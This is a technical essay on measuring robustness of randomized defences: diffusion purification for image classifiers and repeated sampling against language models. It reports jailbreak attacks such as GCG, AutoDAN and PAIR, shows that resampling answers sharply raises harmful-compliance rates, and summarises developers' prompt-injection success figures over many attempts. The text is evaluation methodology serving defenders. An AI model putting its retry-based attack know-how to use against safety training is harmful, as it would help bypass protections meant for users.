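If every image had the same 42.54% chance of being classified correctly on each submission, only 0.02% of images would be classified correctly on all ten. The measured figure is 22.66%, so many images must be classified correctly on nearly every draw and others on almost none.

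An evaluator can't measure the effect of repeated submission with one run per image. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the risk over $M$ submissions requires at least $M$ runs, and that estimates from fewer runs tend to overstate robustness. With one run, the evaluator records each image as always right or always wrong. The average of those records is $c$, but the quantity of interest is $c^M$.

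Counting can also overstate an attack's success. A gradient attack tests an image repeatedly while improving it, so a program that stops at the first error may be recording an unlucky random draw by the defence. Du and colleagues retested images from an older attack, DiffAttack, on fresh noise. The robust accuracy originally reported for DiffAttack was 46.88%, but they measured 55.49% on a single run and 61.57% averaged over 50 runs. The published algorithm for DiffHammer has a related weakness, because it returns the lowest score from all of its iterations, each based on ten draws. If it takes that minimum separately for each image, the figures in the table overstate the attack's success.

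Voting makes the output less random, which limits what an attacker can gain from retries, but it doesn't always raise robust accuracy. Du and colleagues found that averaging 50 runs lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75% at the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget, but raised it from 70.00% to 77.65% under a weaker attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Voting makes likely outcomes nearly certain, so it helps on attacked images that are classified correctly in most runs and hurts on those that are misclassified in most runs. Similarly, Lee and Kim found that at the $\ell_\infty$ budget, with strong noise, combining 40 purifications raised accuracy on unaltered images by 8.17 points but barely changed robust accuracy.

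Kassis and colleagues recommend a majority vote and report that it gives a partial gain against attacks with a standard budget. They then reduce the vote's robust accuracy to about 0% with smooth changes spread across many neighbouring pixels, which noise and denoising don't easily remove. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a rival purification method, also measured 0.0% for a DiffPure variant under that attack with 20 draws per step. These results aren't comparable with the table, because the attack limits how different the image looks rather than how far each pixel value moves.

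### When fresh randomness helps the defender

Lucas and colleagues advise designers to avoid randomness wherever they can. The evidence supports this advice for systems that allow unlimited retries. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters usually keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can retry without limit.

Their more general claim, that randomness isn't the source of these defences' robustness, is too strong when the attacker has only one attempt. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues that revealed DiffPure-style noise to the attacker, robust accuracy was 16.80% when the attacker knew all of the noise, as with a known fixed seed, and 41.02% under the longest attack without that knowledge. An attack like DiffHammer would probably close some of this 24-point gap, but probably not all of it. Ten retries seem to remove most of the benefit of randomness,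 judging by the 22.66% that Wang and colleagues measured on a different classifier.

We can calculate how many retries it takes for a single image. In terms of the earlier measures for attacks before and after the draw, fresh draws are safer than a known fixed seed as long as

$$1 - (1 - V_{\text{before}})^N \;<\; V_{\text{after}}.$$

If $V_{\text{before}}$ is 0.1 and $V_{\text{after}}$ is 0.5, fresh draws are safer for up to six attempts, and the fixed seed is safer for seven or more. In the earlier mixture of 100 models, where $V_{\text{before}}$ is 0.01 and $V_{\text{after}}$ is 1, an attacker who makes ten attempts against fresh draws has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

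Randomness can also deter an attacker who pays for failure. Suppose a success is worth $G$ to the attacker, a failed attempt costs $L$, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. An attempt is worth making only if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a fraudster could gain 1,000 dollars but would lose an account worth 4,000 when caught, an attempt is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 0.8. An image that works 60% of the time isn't worth sending once, and sending it ten times only multiplies the expected loss. But if the seed is fixed and the fraudster knows it, they can test images on a private copy of the classifier and submit only one that is certain to work.

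If a system computes the noise from a secret key and the image itself, the same image always gets the same answer and the attacker can't predict the noise. But the attacker can still retry, because changing one pixel by a single step produces new noise and leaves the image just as effective. To stop retries, the system has to limit attempts by account or device, or recognize images that are almost the same.

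Even where randomness helps, a deterministic defence may do better. Lee and Kim compared DiffPure with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images and uses no randomness afterwards. At the same budget and network size, one adversarially trained network kept 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.01% under projected gradient descent, while DiffPure kept 46.84%. The adversarially trained network was about 2.5 points less accurate than DiffPure on unaltered images. An attacker gains nothing by sending it the same image again. When Lee and Kim put purification in front of a larger adversarially trained network, robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%.

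## Measurements on language models that sample their answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt $q$ and the answer so far, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product over its tokens:

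$$P(y \mid q) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid q,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A model may therefore refuse a harmful request on one run and answer it fully on the next. An attacker can resend the request, as in the experiments with image classifiers, except that here nobody added the randomness as a defence.

To score an attack, evaluators usually have a judge model label the answers. If the judge also samples its verdict, each attempt involves two draws, one for the answer and one for the label. Write $J(q,y)$ for the probability that the judge labels answer $y$ harmful. The measured success probability of a prompt is then

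$$p(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, J(q,y),$$

which takes the place of the error probability. One answer with one verdict gives a single 0 or 1 from this distribution. Fixing the judge's verdicts removes the second draw, but not the judge's mistakes.

### One answer against fifty

Researchers who attack language models often use nearly all their computation to improve a prompt, then test it by generating a single answer. They usually generate it with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured what this approach misses in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*.

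Beyer and colleagues ran five existing attacks on four open models, using the first 100 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Two models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, had ordinary safety training. The other two had extra protection. One was a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called Circuit Breakers, and the other was a version of Llama 2 7B trained to return to refusing even after it has begun to comply. The researchers kept every prompt the attacks produced along the way and sampled many answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and zero means greedy decoding. A judge model called StrongREJECT gave each answer a harm score from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as successful if any answer scored above 0.5.

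The table shows the success rates of two of the attacks, as percentages of requests. GCG searches for prompts using the model's gradients, and AutoDAN evolves them from handwritten templates.

| Model | GCG, 1 answer | GCG, 50 answers | AutoDAN, 1 answer | AutoDAN, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25 | 73 | 61 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 65 | 71 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 3 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
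| Llama 2 7B, extra training | 6 | 37 | 1 | 4 |

Under GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one sampled answer per request but less safe with fifty. The number of answers can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. Beyer and colleagues designed a variant of GCG to make the model's answers more varied. After 250 steps against Llama 3.1 8B, the variant succeeded on 29% of requests with one answer, compared with 37% for ordinary GCG. With fifty answers, it succeeded on 84%, compared with 79% for ordinary GCG.

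Testing only one answer per prompt overstates robustness, and using greedy decoding to produce that answer contributes little to the error. Across all the experiments, 16.4% of greedy answers and 14.1% of individual sampled answers were harmful, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Sampling more answers will always find more failures, so a fair comparison has to count the computation used. A perturbation budget limits attacks on images, but an attacker can rewrite a prompt almost without limit, so Beyer and colleagues limited computation instead. One optimization step used as much computation as sampling between 35 and 392 answers of 256 tokens, depending on the attack. A 250-step run of GCG uses about as much as sampling 23,000 answers, so sampling fifty adds only about 0.2%. At equal computation, adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by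 up to 37 percentage points. In the best cases, attacks with sampling matched the original results with about a hundredth of the computation. Sampling at the end of the search worked about as well as spreading the samples over it.

Optimizing the prompt changed the answers less than one might expect. Throughout the attacks, the harm scores fell into the same two or three clusters: refusals, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. GCG reduced the share of refusals, but on most models the answers that weren't refusals were no more likely to be harmful at the end than at the start. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR (which has another language model rewrite the prompt) consistently improved on their starting prompts.

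An attack that samples one answer at each step can therefore appear to improve only because it has drawn more answers. A control for this is to sample the first prompt as many times as the attack sampled all its prompts combined. Even plain requests, with no attack, can produce harmful answers when sampled repeatedly. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 12% of the plain requests in one attempt, 31% within ten, 56% within a hundred and 71% within a thousand.

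All four models have at most 8 billion parameters, so these numbers are weak evidence about the success rates of much larger models. The numbers also depend on the judge.

### Judge errors over many answers

Suppose a model refuses every request, and the judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals harmful. If the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success within 100 answers is

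$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

To keep this below 5%, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.05% per answer, or one in 2,000.

Missing harmful answers matters much less than judging harmless ones harmful. If 10% of answers are harmful and the judge misses half of them, the measured success rate falls from 10% to 5% on one attempt, but stays above 99% within 100 attempts. A judge accurate enough for single answers may therefore greatly overstate success within many attempts, and its two kinds of error won't cancel out.

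Beyer and colleagues checked for this by having two people regrade 400 answers that the judge had marked harmful. The people agreed with the judge on 59% of the greedy answers, but on only 54% of the answers from runs where a single sampled answer had counted as a success, so that one mistake by the judge would decide the result.

Beyer and colleagues then corrected their success rates for false positives. For GCG against Gemma, the success rate within fifty answers fell only from 73% to 70%, because most successful runs contained several answers marked harmful. This correction seems to assume that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge wrongly marks a certain kind of answer as harmful, and one prompt keeps producing that kind, ten answers marked harmful are hardly better evidence than one.

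Beyer and colleagues say they corrected the rates for single answers by multiplying them by the judge's precision of 59%, but their corrected figures are about 80% of the originals. For GCG against Gemma, they report 20%, but 59% of the original would be about 15%. Using 59% throughout would slightly widen the gap between one answer and fifty, so the main finding doesn't depend on this discrepancy.

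Running a random judge several times on the same answer and taking the majority verdict removes most of the judge's own randomness, but not its consistent mistakes. Human checks are more reliable and needn't take long. Because one harmful answer is enough for a success, a person can read the flagged answers to a request and stop at the first that is really harmful.

### Predicting success within many attempts

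Testing every request a thousand times takes a lot of computation, so an evaluator would like to predict the result from fewer attempts. The average success rate alone isn't enough, because the rate varies between requests, as it did between inputs in the earlier example of two classifiers with the same average. If every request had Gemma's average rate of 25% under GCG, fifty answers would almost certainly include a success, but the measured rate was 73%.

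Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own success probability $\theta$ per attempt. They assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A request with probability $\theta$ survives $N$ independent attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Averaging over the Beta distribution gives

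$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The approximation is for large $N$.

For example, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 9$, so that the average success rate is 0.10. The density is $9(1-\theta)^8$, and the share of requests that survive $N$ attempts is

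$$\int_0^1 9(1-\theta)^{8+N}\,d\theta = \frac{9}{9+N}.$$

| Attempts | Success rate with Beta(1, 9) | If every request had a rate of 0.10 | Large-N approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 10 | 53% | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | 92% | nearly 100% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% | nearly 100% | 99% |

About 9% of the requests in this example have a success rate below 1%, and they make up two-thirds of those that have not succeeded after 100 attempts. The approximation is useless at ten attempts. Feng and colleagues correct it for small $N$ by replacing $N$ with $N + \beta + (\alpha-1)/2$. With these parameters, the corrected version reproduces the exact formula.

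The parameter $\alpha$ depends on how many requests have success rates close to zero. A larger $\alpha$ means that risk grows faster with the number of attempts, because ten times as many attempts multiply the share of surviving requests by about $10^{-\alpha}$. Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage, although their formulas are right.

They tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which makes twelve combinations. For each request they ran 10,000 attempts to establish the true curve. They then drew 100 of those attempts, fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the number of successes per request, and predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Their preferred version starts from the measured rate within $n$ attempts and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

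$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\Big(\frac{n}{N}\Big)^{\hat\alpha}$$

The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into $1-(1-\theta)^N$, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because it assumes that a request with no observed successes will never succeed. A request with a success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

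Two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini show why the shape of the distribution matters. ADV-LLM, which uses a model trained to write attack prompts, succeeded more often on the first attempt, but an attack that only makes random changes to the text overtook it by the fifteenth. Within 1,000 attempts, by one judge's count, ADV-LLM succeeded on 75% of requests and the random changes on 93%. The fitted value of $\alpha$ was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes, so ten times as many attempts would succeed on about 31% of the remaining requests with ADV-LLM and 57% with the random changes.

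An evaluator with a fixed number of attempts should usually spread them over many requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. They also inverted the formula to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of requests. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

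These results support predicting about ten times beyond the data. I would be more cautious about going further, because the Beta model implies that every request eventually succeeds, while some may never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share $\pi$ of unbreakable requests, so that success levels off at $1-\pi$, but a hundred failed attempts aren't enough to distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 0.1%. The Beta distribution passed their statistical checks in nine of the twelve combinations. Most of the prediction errors were underestimates, which make a model look safer than it is, and the largest was about six points.

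The "true" curves also depend on which judge decides what counts as a success. For the random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate within 1,000 attempts was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other. Over that many attempts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per attempt would make 63% of requests look broken even if no attempt had succeeded.

Each attempt in this model uses a newly generated prompt, so $\theta$ is an average over the prompts the attack might produce for a request. An attacker who found the best of those prompts and kept sending it would do better than the curve predicts.

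### What developers report

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. Their figures mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the model reads while working for somebody else. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares several models on a benchmark at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, at 1 and 200 attempts on a computer-use agent, which operates a graphical screen. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that 2025 model. The last column of the table is calculated from the one-attempt rate and does not come from these sources.

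| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Several attempts, if all cases were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
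| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

With safeguards on, the figure for Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts was 57.1%. Only rows from the same test are comparable. An "attempt" may be a different attack rather than another draw with the same prompt, so the spread mixes differences between attacks with the model's randomness.

The Opus 4.5 figures are a useful check on extrapolation. A Beta distribution with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 20.3$ matches the first two almost exactly, at 4.7% and 33%, but predicts 83% within 100 attempts, when the measured figure is 63%. A cruder model, in which 63% of the cases fail with probability 7.5% on each attempt and the rest never fail, fits all three, giving 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three figures are too few to prove that such a split exists, but if it does, ignoring the unbreakable cases made the Beta prediction 20 percentage points too high.

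Anthropic's card also reports tests with Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each scenario. The card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. Against Opus 5, with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding and 0.54% in computer use. The coding successes were spread across 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes all came from one scenario out of 14. An attacker who can keep trying can therefore succeed in a much larger share of the coding scenarios, a difference the average success rates don't show. With so few scenarios, the true shares could be quite different.

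Safeguards can also move the two measures in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, adding a layer that inspects what the model reads lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of broken scenarios from 8 to 11. This may well be chance, since the drop in the success rate amounts to about three successes in 8,000 attempts.

Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who can optimize against the test scenarios themselves. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The number of attempts a test should allow depends on how soon somebody would notice the attack.

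Few developers report this much. VentureBeat compared published safety documents and found results at several numbers of attempts for Claude Opus 4.8, a single score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and no such figures from Google or Meta. OpenAI has since added prompt-injection results to its GPT-5.6 card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that failure rates were low for attacks sent directly in chat and higher for attacks that arrived through tools.

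### Does temperature zero make a model repeatable?

If a model always picks the most probable token, each prompt should have one answer, and a fixed set of successful attacks exists again. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, rely on this to test models trained to play chess. They use a fixed decoding rule to turn each model's probabilities into one move, then search for sequences of legal moves after which the model makes an illegal one. Any such sequence proves that the model hasn't learned the rules. They point out that an earlier method used the probabilities directly, so it needed an arbitrary threshold to decide which moves counted as the model's output.

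On a commercial service, setting the temperature to zero may not make answers repeatable. Feng and colleagues call real-world inference "inherently non-deterministic", citing work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, but they don't test this. One possible cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. A server that processes many users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues the answer from a different token.

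The same doubt applies to judges. Feng and colleagues set both of their judges to temperature zero "to eliminate randomness", but one was GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model whose servers they didn't control. An evaluator can check a judge by sending it the same prompts and answers many times and counting how often its label changes. Differences in the judge's wording don't matter if the label stays the same.

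If setting the temperature to zero makes a model repeatable, an attacker gains nothing by resending the same prompt. When Beyer and colleagues tested plain requests, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 16% of them at temperature zero. That figure wouldn't grow with repetition, whereas at a temperature of 1 it rose from 12% to 71% over a thousand attempts. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 helped less, since the model still complied with 61% of requests within a thousand attempts. An attacker facing a repeatable model can still change a word in the prompt, which may lead to a different answer, just as changing one pixel produces new noise in an image defence that computes its noise from the image.

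## How benchmarks and guidelines treat randomized classifiers, and what a sound test reports

Most published rules for testing a randomized classifier concern how to build an attack. They are less helpful for counting the attack's successes when the same input can fool the classifier on one run and fail on the next.

### The fixed-randomness check

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a checklist of mistakes that had spoiled earlier tests of defences. For randomized defences, they tell evaluators to average over the random choices when building an attack, and to state what the attacker knows about those choices. They also suggest a check on the attack itself:

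1. Fix one draw and use it on every run.
2. Attack this fixed version. If the attack fails, it is probably faulty and needs repair.
3. Once the attack works, restore the randomness slowly and confirm that the success rate begins to fall.

This check would have cast doubt on the early attack on DiffPure with a single seed, because Liu and colleagues found that a similar defence lost most of its accuracy when the attacker knew all the noise.

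The check can mislead in both directions. If the defence puts noise in front of an adversarially trained network, the fixed version may be robust, so a failed attack doesn't mean the attack is broken. An evaluator can find out by running the same attack on a model known to be weak.

An attack can also pass the check and still give a misleading result. In the earlier mixture of two linear classifiers, the averaged attack succeeds 100% of the time when the evaluator fixes which classifier is used, and never when the choice is random. The best attack on the random mixture succeeds half the time, so the drop exaggerates how much the randomness helps.

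The limit applied earlier to DiffPure's stored noise patterns also reveals this error. An attacker who targets only one of the two classifiers succeeds at least half the time, so a measured success rate below 50% means the attack is flawed.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend running attacks that use only the model's outputs. These should do worse than gradient attacks, and if they do better, the gradients are probably misleading. But randomized models were the most common kind on which output-only attacks failed, so for these models the comparison is weak evidence. Running both kinds of attack on the fixed version makes more sense.

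### Rules in AutoAttack and RobustBench

*AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) provides a separate version of its attack program for randomized defences. The standard version runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. The randomized version runs two gradient attacks and averages 20 draws at every step. The code still used these settings in June 2026 and had last been changed in May 2024.

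*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the program, reports nine tests on randomized defences. In all nine, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by 5.9 to 37.7 percentage points. The largest drop, from 47.6% to 9.92%, was for an energy-based model by Grathwohl and colleagues.

Croce and Hein also reported standard deviations over five runs, which allow a rough estimate of how random a defence is. The energy-based model's accuracy on unaltered images was 90.99%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. If each of the 10,000 test images had an independent 9% chance of an error in each run, the standard deviation would be about 0.29 points. The much smaller figure suggests that the model was consistently right or consistently wrong on nearly every image.

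AutoAttack decides after a single run whether an image already fools a randomized classifier, and its remaining attacks then skip that image. One chance misclassification therefore counts as a success and ends the search, although another attack might have found an image that works far more often. Buntender pointed this out on GitHub in *Fixed evaluation of models with random defenses* and proposed running each candidate several times and keeping the most reliable one. The change was still waiting for approval in March 2026. The attack in *DiffAttack* (2023) addresses the early stopping by continuing to improve an image after its first success.

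Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) exclude randomized classifiers from *RobustBench*, their public ranking of image classifiers, which admits only models with a "fully deterministic forward pass". Their main reasons are that averaging over draws may not be enough to make standard attacks work, and that robust accuracy is defined differently when the label can change between runs. They accept that randomness can improve robustness and that the rule might bias the ranking, and they promised to lift it if somebody developed a reliable standard test.

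The rule was still on the *RobustBench* project page in May 2026. The page describes most randomized defences as making attacks harder without adding much robustness. It exempts defences with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing, from that criticism, but doesn't clearly say whether the ranking accepts them.

The bias may be small so far. Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 46.84% for DiffPure, which would place it below 71 of the 76 CIFAR-10 models listed at the same budget. The comparison is approximate, because RobustBench counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, while the DiffPure figure averages over random runs.

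RobustBench also excludes models that run an optimization loop for each input. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested a range of defences that do such extra computation. None was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed model, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect. Croce, Gowal and colleagues still consider the approach promising, and extended the 2019 checklist with concrete steps for testing it.

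### A test in seven steps

The published rules leave gaps, mostly about attempts and repeated runs. The procedure below fills them by combining the 2019 advice with the measures and experiments from earlier sections.

1. State who makes the draw, and whether the attacker moves before or after it.
2. State how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether each one gets an independent draw.
3. Choose the matching success measure, such as the average error probability for one attempt or ASR@N for several.
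4. Attack a fixed-seed version first, then restore the randomness.
5. Raise the number of draws per gradient step until success stops rising.
6. Score the chosen altered inputs on fresh draws.
7. Report how $p(x')$ varies across inputs, along with the error on unaltered inputs.

Steps 1 to 3 come before any attack, so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards. In step 1, a defender who relies on a secret has to show that it can stay secret. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret and that an attacker can't extract it with queries. Fresh random choices meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

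Step 5 can change the result a lot. Liu and colleagues attacked four purification defences with 20 gradient steps. Increasing the number of draws per step from one to ten lowered robust accuracy by 12 to 13 points for every defence, in one case from 60.25% to 47.27%. The longer attack described earlier lowered that defence's accuracy further, so stopping at ten draws would have been too early.

The evaluator also has to tune the size of each step. Lee and Kim's attack left DiffPure with 46.84% accuracy at a step size of 0.005 but 62.93% at 0.025. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often, and the same check works for the number of draws.

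A weak attack's success rate can also stop rising, so at least one attack should compare error probabilities directly, as Dbouk and Shanbhag's does.

### What failed attempts can rule out

Suppose an altered image never fools the classifier in 100 fresh runs. Its error probability could still be well above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which 100 failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

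$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.03.$$

If $n$ runs produce no success, the bound is about $3/n$. For 100 runs that is 3%, and at that error probability an attacker who made 100 further attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs many more runs than the attacker will have attempts.

| Runs without a success | Upper bound on $p$ | Upper bound on ASR@10 | Upper bound on ASR@100 |
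|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.30% | 3.0% |

To bring the bound on ASR@100 down to 5%, the evaluator needs about 5,840 runs without a success. Each of these bounds applies to a single image, so an evaluator who calculates them for 1,000 images should expect the true error probability to exceed the bound for up to 50 images.

Estimating the average success rate over the test set takes far fewer runs. With 1,000 images and one fresh run each, its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

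Success within $N$ attempts requires repeated runs of each image. If an image fools the classifier on $c$ of $n$ fresh runs, and $n$ is at least $N$, an unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}.$$

This is the share of all groups of $N$ recorded runs that contain at least one success. For an image with 2 successes in 20 runs, it gives 76% for ten attempts. Putting the observed rate of 10% into $1-(1-p)^{10}$ gives 65%. The second method never gives a higher figure than the first, and on average it understates the attacker's chance of success.

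### Why the best candidate needs a retest

Attack programs usually try many altered versions of an image and keep the one that seems to work best. With a randomized classifier, that version may have seemed best only by chance.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 candidates, each with a true error probability of 0.1, and runs each one ten times. A given candidate has only a 0.16% chance of five or more successes. But with so many candidates, the chance that at least one of them reaches five is

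$$1 - (1 - 0.00163)^{1000} \approx 80\%.$$

The evaluator would then report that the image works at least half the time, when it really works a tenth of the time. Running the classifier on the chosen image another 100 times would produce about ten successes and reveal the mistake. These new draws must not be used to choose the image. If the evaluator retests several candidates and again picks the best, that image needs to be tested with another set of fresh draws.

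Keeping only the top candidate could also discard a better one. Suppose one extra candidate has a true error probability of 0.5. It has an 83% chance of four or more successes in ten runs, but about 13 of the weak candidates will also reach four. If the evaluator keeps the best 20 and runs each another 100 times, the strong candidate will be among them about four times in five, and the longer test will then almost certainly identify it.

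Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as broken if any attack fools the classifier on it. This rule works well for deterministic classifiers, but it has the same bias for randomized ones. Suppose the classifier misclassifies an image with probability 0.1, and none of five attacks raises that probability. With one run per attack, the image still has a 41% chance of being counted as broken. The evaluator should use one set of draws to choose the best attack for each image and a separate set to score that attack.

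### The objection about cost

All this takes a lot of computation. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) say in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that complicated transformations and heavy computation make such defences hard to evaluate. One defence they discuss, BaRT, uses 25 kinds of transformation, each with its own random settings. Croce and Hein tested one defence on only 1,000 images because it took so much computation.

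The objection is reasonable for researchers with limited compute, but a real attacker can often use more compute per image because they may need to attack only one, while an evaluator has to attack hundreds or thousands. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

Skipping the retest on fresh draws saves very little computation, because the attack accounts for most of it. At its usual 100 steps, AutoAttack's randomized version computes 4,000 gradients per image (two attacks of 100 steps each, with 20 draws per step). Scoring the result on 200 fresh draws adds at most 5% to that, and less in practice because scoring doesn't need gradients.

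There are better ways to save:

- Find the right number of draws and the right step size on 100 images, then use those settings for the rest.
- Attack fewer images. With 200 images, the standard error of the average success rate is at most 3.5 points, which is enough to detect a defence that loses most of its claimed robustness.
- Stop early if a cheap attack has already disproved the claim.
- Use few draws per step at the start of the search and more near the end.
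- For a mixture of a few models, calculate $p(x')$ exactly by running every model once.
- For success within thousands of attempts, fit a distribution of success rates, such as the Beta model used for language models, and label the result as an extrapolation.

If even this is impractical, a designer could remove the randomness and test the deterministic version with standard tools, though the result would apply only to that version.

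### A sample report

Speckle is an invented defence that adds random noise to each image before a fixed network classifies it. All the numbers in this example are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who makes the draw | The server, with a cryptographic generator, after each image arrives |
| What the attacker knows | The network and the distribution of the noise, but not the draw |
| Perturbation budget | 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$ |
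| Attempts | One, or ten with independent draws |
| How the system decides | It acts on each answer separately |
| Attack on a fixed seed | Fools the classifier on 97% of images |
| Success with 1, 10, 40 and 80 draws per step | 21%, 32%, 35% and 35% |
| Choice of altered image | Best of five candidates, with 50 runs each |
| Final scoring | 1,000 test images, with 200 fresh runs each |

The next table groups the 1,000 images by error probability, first without an attack and then with one. The probabilities are rounded to keep the example simple.

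| Error probability | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in 200 runs | 850 | 300 |
| About 0.05 | 100 | 200 |
| About 0.3 | 0 | 200 |
| About 0.8 | 50 | 0 |
| About 0.95 | 0 | 300 |

The success measures follow from these groups. The margins are 95% intervals that allow for the choice of test images.

| Measure | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Error on one attempt | 4.5% ± 1.1 | 35.5% ± 2.5 |
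| At least one error in ten attempts | 9.0% ± 1.5 | 57.5% ± 2.7 |

The attack raises the error on a single attempt by 31 percentage points. Retries make little difference for the 300 altered images that nearly always fool Speckle, but each of the 200 with an error probability of 0.05 has a 40% chance of fooling it at least once in ten attempts.

Each of the 300 altered images with no observed errors could still have an error probability of up to about 1.5%, so the test supports a claim about ten attempts but not about a thousand.
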